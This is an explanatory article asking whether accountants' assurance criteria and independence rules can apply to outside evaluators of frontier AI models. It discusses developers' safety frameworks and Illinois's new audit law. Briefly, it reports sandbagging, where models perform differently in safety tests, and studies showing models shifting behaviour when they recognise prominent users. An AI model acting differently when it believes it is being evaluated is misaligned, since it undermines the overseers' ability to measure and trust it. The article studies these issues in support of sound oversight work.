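# Can AI evaluators be held to auditors' independence rules when no accepted criteria exist?

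## What does an auditor's opinion rest on?

Assurance is a qualified outsider's written conclusion, based on evidence, about information that other people will rely on. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which an auditor examines a company's accounts and reports whether they follow the accounting rules. Investors and banks want the report because they cannot check the accounts themselves and have some reason to doubt the company's word. They need the auditor to be independent, meaning free of anything that might bias the conclusion. They also need the auditor to have criteria, which are rules for what to measure, how to measure it, and what counts as a pass.

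Outsiders now also test AI models for dangerous abilities or weak protections. These evaluators face many of the same pressures as auditors. The accountants' rules on independence are an obvious place to look for a remedy, but they developed around accounts that already had criteria for judging them.

### Auditing a warehouse of chairs

Suppose a wholesaler of garden chairs states in its annual accounts that it holds inventory worth £120,000. The company's management is the responsible party because it answers for the chairs. In this case, it also answers for the figure. The standards call the auditor the "practitioner". The intended users are the people the auditor expects to act on the report, such as the shareholders and a bank that lends against the inventory.

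The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for audits and other assurance work. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance other than financial audits, and the board published with it a framework for all assurance, including audits. Under the framework, every engagement has at least three parties (the auditor, the company and the users of the auditor's report), and the auditor cannot also be one of the other two. The company may be one of the users, but not the only one. The company may also hire the auditor, and usually does, which causes much of the worry about independence.

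The framework separates the thing measured from the result of measuring it. The chairs are the underlying subject matter, and the £120,000 is the subject matter information, the number that results when someone applies criteria to the chairs. The auditor gives an opinion on whether that number is free from material misstatement ("material" meaning large enough to sway a user's decision). The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the information as reported and a proper measurement in accordance with the criteria. Without criteria, an auditor could not call the figure wrong, because there would be no proper measurement to compare it with.

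For inventory, the criteria are in the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 2 Inventories* (2026), an international accounting standard. A company must value its stock at cost or at net realisable value, whichever is lower. Net realisable value is the estimated selling price, less the costs of finishing the goods and selling them. IAS 2 allows two formulas for the cost of interchangeable goods. Say the wholesaler bought 5,000 chairs at £28 each, then 5,000 more at £32, and has 4,000 left. The first-in, first-out formula treats the remaining chairs as all coming from the later batch, which gives a cost of £128,000. The weighted average is £30 a chair, which gives £120,000, and either figure complies with the standard.

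If the chairs will sell for £40 each and cost £5 each to sell, net realisable value is £35 a chair and the stock stays in the accounts at cost. If a cheaper rival has pushed the price down to £30, net realisable value is £25, and the company has to write the stock down to £100,000 and take the loss in that year's accounts. The rule leaves some room, £8,000 in this case. But an auditor who still finds £120,000 in the accounts after the price has fallen can say that the figure is £20,000 too high and cite the sentence in IAS 2 that it breaches.

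An auditor's opinion also rests on evidence. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, publishes the British version of the international standard on auditing inventory. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 501* (2022), since replaced by its *ISA (UK) 501* (2025), requires an auditor to attend the company's stock count if the inventory is material, unless attendance is impracticable. Inconvenience alone does not make it impracticable. The auditor evaluates management's instructions for the count, watches the staff carry them out, and inspects the goods for damage and age. The auditor also does test counts, tracing items from the records to the shelves to check that they exist, and from the shelves to the records to check that the company has recorded them. An auditor who cannot attend may look for other evidence, such as paperwork showing that the goods were later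 sold. If no substitute provides enough evidence, the auditor must modify the opinion.

Auditors have a lot of discretion over their procedures, such as how many chairs to count and which warehouses to visit. The IAASB makes the practitioner responsible for the nature, timing and extent of these procedures. Auditors have no comparable discretion over the rule for converting a count of 4,000 chairs into a value in pounds.

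The engagement ends with a written report that gives one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner gives an opinion that the figure complies with the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a practitioner with poor criteria cannot solve the problem by offering the lower level.

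### Attestation and direct engagements

The wholesaler valued its own chairs and the auditor checked the result. ISAE 3000 calls this pattern an attestation engagement: someone other than the practitioner measures or evaluates the subject matter against the criteria, and the practitioner concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. One of the standard's own examples is a sustainability report that a company's management prepares and an outsider checks. (That example is about to date. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), a new standard takes over sustainability assurance for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.)

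In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring and reports the result together with the conclusion. For example, if the bank distrusts the wholesaler's records altogether, it might hire an accountant to count and value the chairs from scratch. The accountant's figure is then the subject matter information. The wholesaler cannot turn this into an attestation engagement afterwards by signing a statement that accepts responsibility for the figure, because the type of engagement depends on who did the measuring.

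Direct engagements have an obvious weakness, because the practitioner vouches for a number they produced. The IAASB concedes in its framework that practitioners are not independent of information they prepared. The board sees value in the work because the practitioner is still independent of the chairs, the company, the bank and anyone else who will use the report, and still gathers evidence to an auditor's standard. In the framework's example, someone who merely compiled a statement of greenhouse gas emissions would take the monitoring devices' readings as given. A practitioner in a direct engagement would calibrate the devices, or test another person's calibration as thoroughly as in an attestation engagement. The board wrote the detailed requirements in ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements, but practitioners may apply them to direct engagements, adapting them as needed.

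In both kinds of engagement, somebody measures something against criteria, which is a different act from writing the criteria. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction. One person might measure it by the number of complaints a company resolves to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. A company that resolves complaints well but gets few repeat purchases would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Somebody has to choose between the measures before the counting starts, because you can't tell which one to use by counting carefully.

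The criteria for the chairs come from IAS 2, first issued in October 1975. The present version comes from the International Accounting Standards Board, which has no stake in this wholesaler's results. Not all criteria come from an outside standard-setter. The ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, gives the examples of a company's internal code of conduct and the number of times a committee should meet in a year. ISAE 3000 even allows criteria designed for a single engagement, provided they pass its five tests of suitability.

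### Threats and safeguards

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) sets out the rules on independence in its *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*. A practitioner who works under ISAE 3000 has to follow this Code or rules at least as demanding. IESBA's *Now Available* (2025) announced the current edition on 7 October 2025. Some revisions in that edition, including new sections on using the work of outside experts, start to take effect on 15 December 2026. Professional bodies adopt the Code for their own members, as the ACCA does in *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

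The Code requires auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion without influences that compromise one's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that an informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. An auditor whose judgement is uncompromised still fails the requirement if they don't appear independent.

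IESBA did not try to list every situation that could go wrong. It gave accountants a method instead, partly to stop them from reasoning that whatever the Code does not forbid must be allowed. The accountant identifies threats, evaluates them, and addresses any that are too serious to leave alone. Threats fall into five categories, and one set of facts can create several at once:

- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the accountant's judgement. An auditor who owns shares in the chair wholesaler has this problem.
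- Self-review is the threat that accountants will not properly question an earlier judgement or piece of work, their own or a colleague's, on which the present job relies. An accountant might install a client's financial systems and then report on how well they work.
- Advocacy is the threat that the accountant will promote a client's position so far that objectivity suffers, for instance by lobbying for a law on the client's behalf.
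- Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the accountant too sympathetic to the client, or too ready to accept its work. A sister on the client's board could have that effect.
- Intimidation is the threat that pressure, real or perceived, will deter the accountant from acting objectively. A client may threaten to dismiss the auditor in a dispute, or the auditor may feel pressed to agree because the client knows more about the subject.

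To evaluate a threat, the accountant has to decide whether it is at an acceptable level. Under the Code, it is acceptable if a hypothetical "reasonable and informed third party" would probably agree that the accountant still complies with the profession's ethical principles despite the threat. The third party weighs all the relevant facts that the accountant knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time. This person need not be an accountant, but does need enough knowledge and experience to understand the accountant's conclusions and judge them impartially.

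If the threat is too high, the accountant may be able to remove its cause. The auditor with shares in the wholesaler can sell them. Otherwise the accountant looks for safeguards, which the ACCA text defines as actions that effectively reduce a threat to an acceptable level. If the auditor's colleagues set up the wholesaler's stock records, a qualified reviewer from outside the team could go over the audit work, or a second accounting firm could redo part of it. The Code suggests that bringing in another firm might help against any of the five threats. The definition excludes training requirements, complaints systems and professional discipline, because the accountant does not take them as actions against a particular threat. The accountant considers them earlier, when judging how serious the threat is.

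Some threats have no remedy. A sole practitioner whose husband is the wholesaler's finance director has no colleague to hand the audit to, and ending the marriage is not a realistic option. When the accountant can neither remove the cause nor find a safeguard that works, the Code requires the accountant to decline or end the engagement, however good the accountant's intentions. When a safeguard is in place, the accountant still has to apply the third party test again to the overall result, and re-evaluate the threat if new facts come up.

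The Code also warns of biases that can arise without financial or family ties. It names eight, including anchoring (relying too heavily on the first piece of information received) and groupthink, and recommends expert advice, consultation and training to counter them. It discusses these biases only briefly, and most of its examples of threats concern relationships, money and past work.

### Who evaluates AI models

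AI evaluators are people or organisations outside the developer (the company that trains a model) who test the model or review the developer's safety work. Some are non-profits, such as METR in California, which measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can complete on its own. Others are commercial firms, such as Irregular, which specialises in security testing. Governments have also set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer typically gives an evaluator access to a model, often before release. The evaluator tries to find out whether the model could, for example, help a novice to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a user can get round its protections. Sometimes the evaluator runs few or no tests and instead reads the developer's safety report to judge whether its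 evidence supports its conclusions.

An evaluator who tests a model is in roughly the same position as the accountant the bank sent to count the chairs, and one who reviews a developer's report is closer to the wholesaler's auditor. Neither has to be an accountant to work under ISAE 3000, which is open to any competent practitioner who accepts rules on ethics and quality control as demanding as the accountants' own. The accountants' method can also deal with an evaluator who holds shares in the developer or has a sister who works there, much as it would with an auditor checking stock. But evaluators often choose the test, the method and the threshold themselves or adopt the developer's, and they have no accepted standard like IAS 2 to measure against. Can rules that accountants made for people who measure against someone else's criteria still keep bias in check when the evaluator or the developer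 has written the criteria?

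## Do AI evaluators have anything like accounting standards?

No accepted standard defines what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026. That alone would not stop an accountant from taking the work, because ISAE 3000 allows purpose-built criteria if they pass its five tests of suitability. The same tests can be used to check the criteria AI evaluators use now.

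### Established criteria and the duty to refuse

The IAASB lets practitioners presume that what it calls established criteria are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. Established criteria, such as IAS 2, come from law or regulation, or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process. Criteria from an expert body must also be relevant to what users need to know. Practitioners must work out whether criteria are suitable if they come from a journal article, an industry group with no transparent process, a firm that sells its own method, or the people preparing the information.

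Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They must have all five characteristics, so even very clear criteria fail if they give biased results. The IAASB leaves the weight of each characteristic to professional judgement, and criteria that suit one engagement may not suit another. For instance, a regulator's reporting rules may not be useful to a wider group of readers.

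Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable must raise the problem with the client. If the client can't fix it, the practitioner must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the work, and even then may not claim to have followed ISAE 3000. A practitioner who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing. One who continues must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one, or decline to give any.

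This duty restricts only what a practitioner may call the work. An accountant with unsuitable criteria could still run some tests for a client as a consultant, and an AI evaluator who never mentions ISAE 3000 breaks no accounting rule by publishing a result. But neither could present their results as assurance under the standard.

### Relevance, completeness, neutrality and understandability

Many of the criteria for dangerous capabilities are in frontier AI frameworks, documents in which developers state which severe risks they test for, what thresholds they set, and what they will do when a model reaches one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve developers that had published a framework. Three of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

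Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps users make decisions. The frameworks meet this requirement reasonably well. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so a test result directly affects whether it releases the model. The frameworks' weakness is that the tests don't always measure the dangerous ability itself, since a model may answer exam questions about viruses without being able to help someone grow one.

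Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change a user's decision. The frameworks have some acknowledged gaps. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category. Because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, it gives priority to the biological tests and treats their results as indicators for the whole category. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that can automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. These are sensible ways to use limited effort, but they mean that a user worried about nerve agents has to rely mainly on tests about pathogens.

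Neutral criteria produce information that is free from bias. AI developers' thresholds may not be neutral, because developers write them for their own models and can change them. Google's framework, for example, sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, the company may respond by moving the alert threshold. Sometimes that will be right, because the alert came too early. But an outsider who sees only the new threshold can't tell whether Google corrected a mistake or loosened the threshold for its own convenience.

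Understandable criteria produce information that the intended users can follow. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who design, write or study AI evaluations. They heard that reports mostly assume a technical audience, and that policymakers, short of time and expertise, read them only at a high level. The IAASB also requires criteria to be available to the intended users, which is a problem when the criteria include questions about making weapons. But its standard allows criteria to be available only to those users, as long as the report alerts readers to the restriction.

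Passing these four tests looks possible for AI evaluators with some effort, but reliability is much harder. Reliable criteria allow different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Two accountants may value the same garden chairs differently, but they can trace the difference to a choice of formula that IAS 2 permits. AI evaluators may disagree about the threshold or the testing method, and may report so little that nobody can find out why they disagreed.

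### Three definitions of the same danger

All three frameworks contain a threshold for AI that helps relatively ordinary people to use weapons of mass destruction. They define it differently:

| Framework | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None in the definition |
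| OpenAI | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A world without generative AI |

Suppose a model could coach a chemistry graduate through making a known nerve agent, but not through dispersing it. It would seem to cross OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating the threat, but might not cross Anthropic's, which also mentions deployment. Google's definition considers the attacker's resources instead of their education, as well as expected harm. Expected harm depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, which no test of the model can measure.

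The thresholds for more advanced weapons differ too. Anthropic's applies when a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists now needed to develop a novel weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies when a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could use laboratory equipment to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated biological threat, even a known one, without human involvement. If a model could complete that cycle only for known threats, OpenAI's policy would be to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would not apply, and under its threshold for known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections.

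The wording also leaves room for disagreement within a single framework. OpenAI asks whether a model gives "meaningful" assistance to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria, and two evaluators applying a definition this vague probably could not be sure of agreeing.

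The developers are fairly open about the problem. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that different actors may have very different views of good risk assessment. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its policy's change log that it had become harder to rule out that a model had passed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that a model had critical cyber capabilities.

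Accounting standards also rely on judgement. Net realisable value, for example, is an estimate, and honest people can differ about what a chair will sell for. But once the chairs sell, the auditor can compare the price with the estimate. Short of a real attack, evaluators have no similar way to check an estimate of how much a model would help a terrorist.

The definitions also keep changing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel weapons. Also in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Accounting standards such as IAS 2 change too, but a company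 can't amend the standards it reports under.

### The same model, tested differently

Even evaluators who agree on a threshold have to decide how much elicitation to do, meaning how far to use prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. If a model completes a task on 5% of its tries, and the tries are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. The 5% figure is the better guide to what happens when someone tries once and gives up, while the 64% figure is better for a patient attacker who can recognise a correct answer. An evaluator can report either figure or both, and there are no established criteria for choosing.

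In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed a year of its own testing and disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers and prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. An outside evaluator who used those techniques might still have reported a higher score for the same model, and both the evaluator and Anthropic could have said they were following Anthropic's policy.

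A related difficulty is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. OpenAI says evaluators can respond either by finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or by using a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Both responses are defensible, and they could easily lead to different verdicts.

Rankings of models have the same problem. In an Alignment Science Blog post about tests for misbehaviour, Anthropic cautioned that failure rates might differ across models partly because it had not found the set-up most likely to bring out the failure in each one. A model with a low rate may be safer, or the researchers may just have found a more effective set-up for the model it was compared with.

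#### Models that recognise the tester

The identity of the tester can also affect the result. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published experiments on what happens when a model knows who is using it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, worked mainly with Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that puts the email address of a logged-in user where the model can read it. They gave the model 280 different user identities, in four groups of 70:

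- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the well-known ones
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary members of the US public

The underlying tasks stayed the same. The model had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving very hard exam questions, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

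On average, the differences between well-known AI people and members of the public were small. With the well-known people, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, it put its chance of solving the hard questions 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of ten. The differences were much larger for particular individuals. When the same borderline requests supposedly came from different people, Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, got substantive help 8.1 points more often than the average member of the public, and Emily Bender, a linguist, got it 13 points less often.

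The effect also depended on the set-up. When Zhong and colleagues used an email address that Askell had published, the model was 11 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With an address they had constructed from her name and employer, the drop was only 3.3 points. They then tried her identity on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour than they did with ordinary users, with a statistically significant drop in 16. But when they ran all 280 identities on the model GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest shift, and Askell ranked 45th. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for a user's fame.

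The experiments by Zhong and colleagues show that, unlike in a count of chairs, the apparent identity of the person running an AI test is one of the test's conditions, and sometimes a significant one. But they did not measure whether a model's ability to help with weapons changes with the tester. Their capability task asked the model to estimate its chance of solving a problem, not to solve it. On the borderline requests, which come closest to a safety test, the average rate of outright refusal was much the same for famous AI people as for anyone else.

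Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko of this problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Evaluators could test under made-up names, as many already do, but Zhong and colleagues suggest that this may miss behaviour that appears only with real, important people. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't help much either, because the model mentioned recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials in the main experiment.

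### What evaluation reports leave out

Differences in method would do less harm if readers could see them. Staufer and colleagues propose a standard disclosure form, the audit card, which an evaluator could publish separately or include in an existing report. The evaluator would record their expertise and background, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

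Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They scored each item 0 if the report left it out, 1 if the information was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes pay and conflicts of interest.

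Only three of the 20 reports gave any details about how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about the people hired to provide a human score for comparison, not the main evaluation team. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. Seven stated what access or resources the evaluators had. None specified when its findings would go out of date, although a developer can retrain a model soon after a test. Practice varied even within one company, as four documents from Google DeepMind had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44.

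The sample is small and the scale is coarse. The newest report dates from February 2025, so practice may have improved since. The scores measure only how much a report disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean that the testing was bad. For example, a report that disclosed it had no review, and explained why, would get full marks for that item.

Non-disclosure is by itself a serious problem for the independence rules, though, because the accountants' method depends on what a reasonable and informed third party would conclude about a threat. Readers can't make that judgment if a report doesn't state who paid the evaluator or what the contract allowed. Rules on disclosure were also patchy. Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and 2 for disclosure about access.

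### Standards that govern the process

AI has several published standards. The best known in the US is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023. It is voluntary and organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It covers reporting fairly well, and Staufer and colleagues found that it called for every item on their audit card except access. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so a developer could follow the framework faithfully and set its threshold for biological weapons almost anywhere.

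ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires a company to manage its AI through policies, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting mistakes. An outside body can certify that the company meets these requirements. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so two developers with quite different thresholds could both hold it.

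Guidance on testing comes closer to what evaluators need. Staufer and colleagues point to a list of 46 good practices for designing benchmarks and to METR's work on a portable standard for capability evaluations. These can make methods more consistent, but they don't determine which score is dangerous. Researchers are still working on that. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) proposes a way to judge when a model has crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is a preprint from July 2026, not yet the work of a recognised standard-setter.

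The closest thing to shared criteria may be a set of security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.
Anthropic and Google both refer to these levels in their frameworks. But RAND warned that its specific benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Google quotes the warning. The levels also concern how hard a model is to steal rather than how dangerous it is.

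### The case for using existing assurance methods now

Accounting bodies and firms tend to be more optimistic. They think practitioners can apply existing assurance methods to AI without waiting for an AI equivalent of IAS 2. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 supports this view, because it allows an engagement on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect. An accountant could check whether a developer ran every test it promised before releasing a model, and whether it reported the scores accurately. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as established criteria for an engagement on the developer's management system.

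Users can also agree on criteria for their own purposes. A government department buying a model might agree with the developer and the practitioner on the tests, the number of attempts and a maximum score. The report would have to warn other readers that it might not suit their needs. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose when the intended users helped select the criteria, so this arrangement has an advantage over letting the developer choose everything.

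These are good reasons not to dismiss the accountants' methods. But an engagement of the first kind covers the developer's conduct, and a developer can keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model. The government department's agreed tests would cover the model itself, but only for that department, and only if its experts knew what to ask for. The IAASB recognizes the risk that a narrow engagement will make a client look better than it should. It suggests that a practitioner reporting on only part of a subject consider whether that part will meet the users' needs, and whether the client has left out something more significant with a worse result. For an AI developer, the omitted part could well be whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

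## Who decides what counts as passing an AI evaluation?

The developer usually decides what counts as passing. Even where a law requires an outsider to check a company's safety work, the outsider mostly uses thresholds that the company chose. Evaluators who design their own tests have more influence, though some publish scores without saying what score would be acceptable. Public bodies have begun to tell developers what to test for and how carefully, but they have so far avoided specifying what level of capability is too high.

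### Illinois and the developer's thresholds

Illinois has the first US law that requires independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laws in California and New York made developers publish safety frameworks but did not require audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its heaviest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet these criteria. From 1 January 2028, each of them must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it.

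The legislature did define the catastrophic risks that the framework has to address. Each must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

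The Act leaves each developer to decide how capable a model must be before such an incident becomes a serious possibility. Section 10(a)(2) requires the developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No state official has to approve the thresholds or the reasons for changing them.

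Suppose a developer promises to add certain protections before releasing any model that scores above 60% on a test of help with biological weapons. In March it raises the threshold to 80% and publishes its reasons. In April it releases a model that scores 70%, without the extra protections. An auditor could find that the developer had complied with its framework all year. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the published reasons could still be weak. Readers could at least see that the threshold had changed.

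### What the Illinois auditor may and must do

Section 10(d) requires the developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

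The Act has strict financial rules against the more obvious self-interest threats. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, which would rule out a firm that owns the developer's shares. The developer may pay for the work, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act has no express rule about self-review, so it doesn't clearly stop a consultancy from helping to write a framework and then auditing the developer's compliance with it. The word "independent" or the auditing standards might stop this, but the Act doesn't define the word or name the standards.

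The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The section doesn't mention access to the models. To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. These precautions are understandable for documents about weapons, but they could make it difficult for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

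The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to address them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages conflicts, and describe the method and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

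These disclosures would improve on current practice, since most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined contained no details about conflicts of interest or contracts.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies the rule covers, which have revenues of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty for breaking a framework also gives developers a reason to promise less in it.

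### Do the auditing standards exist?

Opponents of the bill focused on the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards". NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), which the technology trade association submitted to a House committee on 26 May, states that "no such standards currently exist for frontier model safety". NetChoice argued that the bill did not specify how to conduct the audits, what they should assess, how to certify auditors or how to develop the missing standards, so companies would have to meet unspecified requirements or risk penalties. A week later, in its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice asked the governor to veto the bill or at least strike out section 10(d).

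In its testimony, NetChoice objected to a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a vague definition of risks to children. Neither is in the main provisions of the Act as passed, so NetChoice may have been describing an earlier draft. Its complaint about "meaningful human oversight" still applies, because the Act uses the phrase without defining it.

Other industry groups made similar objections. A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said Illinois would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. According to Akerman, the Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted Illinois to study the idea before requiring audits, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. OpenAI and Anthropic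 supported the bill.

The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* mentions the Big Four accounting firms as candidates, along with METR, Transluce and Averi. Qualified auditors may be scarce for a while. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns developers that traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. Even if developers can find enough auditors, Didech's reply doesn't settle what criteria the auditors will use.

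The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives a better answer in *Show Your Work* (2026). It points out that the audit is modest, because the auditor has to verify that the developer followed its published framework and doesn't have to decide how dangerous the model is or whether its protections are adequate. The centre also thinks the wait until 2028 gives auditors and developers time to prepare, and that the law will encourage them to develop the missing expertise and methods.

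NetChoice conflated auditing standards with criteria. Auditing standards govern how an auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion, while criteria are what the auditor compares the evidence with. ISAE 3000 is already an auditing standard in this sense. Under the Illinois law, the developer's framework supplies most of the criteria. If the framework commits the developer to testing every model for cyber capabilities at least two weeks before release, an auditor can compare the test dates with the release dates.

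Auditors have to use more judgement when the framework is less specific. The law firm Cooley (2026) expects the audits to involve complex judgements about model safety and whether protections work, which seems a much bigger job than the one the NYU centre describes. The text of section 10(d) supports the centre's reading. But if a developer promises "adequate" protections, an auditor can't check the promise without deciding what is adequate, which is the kind of judgement Cooley expects. The centre concedes that some commitments in existing frameworks are too vague to audit meaningfully, such as a statement that the company "may" seek outside advice.

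Practitioners who knowingly accept unsuitable criteria can't claim to have followed ISAE 3000, even when the law requires the work. The Illinois law requires the audit and also requires the auditor to follow accepted standards. If the commitments in a developer's framework are too vague, an accountant working under ISAE 3000 might be unable to do both. NetChoice is wrong that the audits are impossible, but they will be only as good as the frameworks, and the Act gives developers little reason to write demanding ones.

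### METR's two roles

METR helped invent the kind of document that the Illinois auditors will check. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer would say what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improved. Anthropic published its first policy the same month.

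METR proposed what a policy should cover but didn't set common thresholds. Developers set their own, so the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define weapons risk in three different ways.

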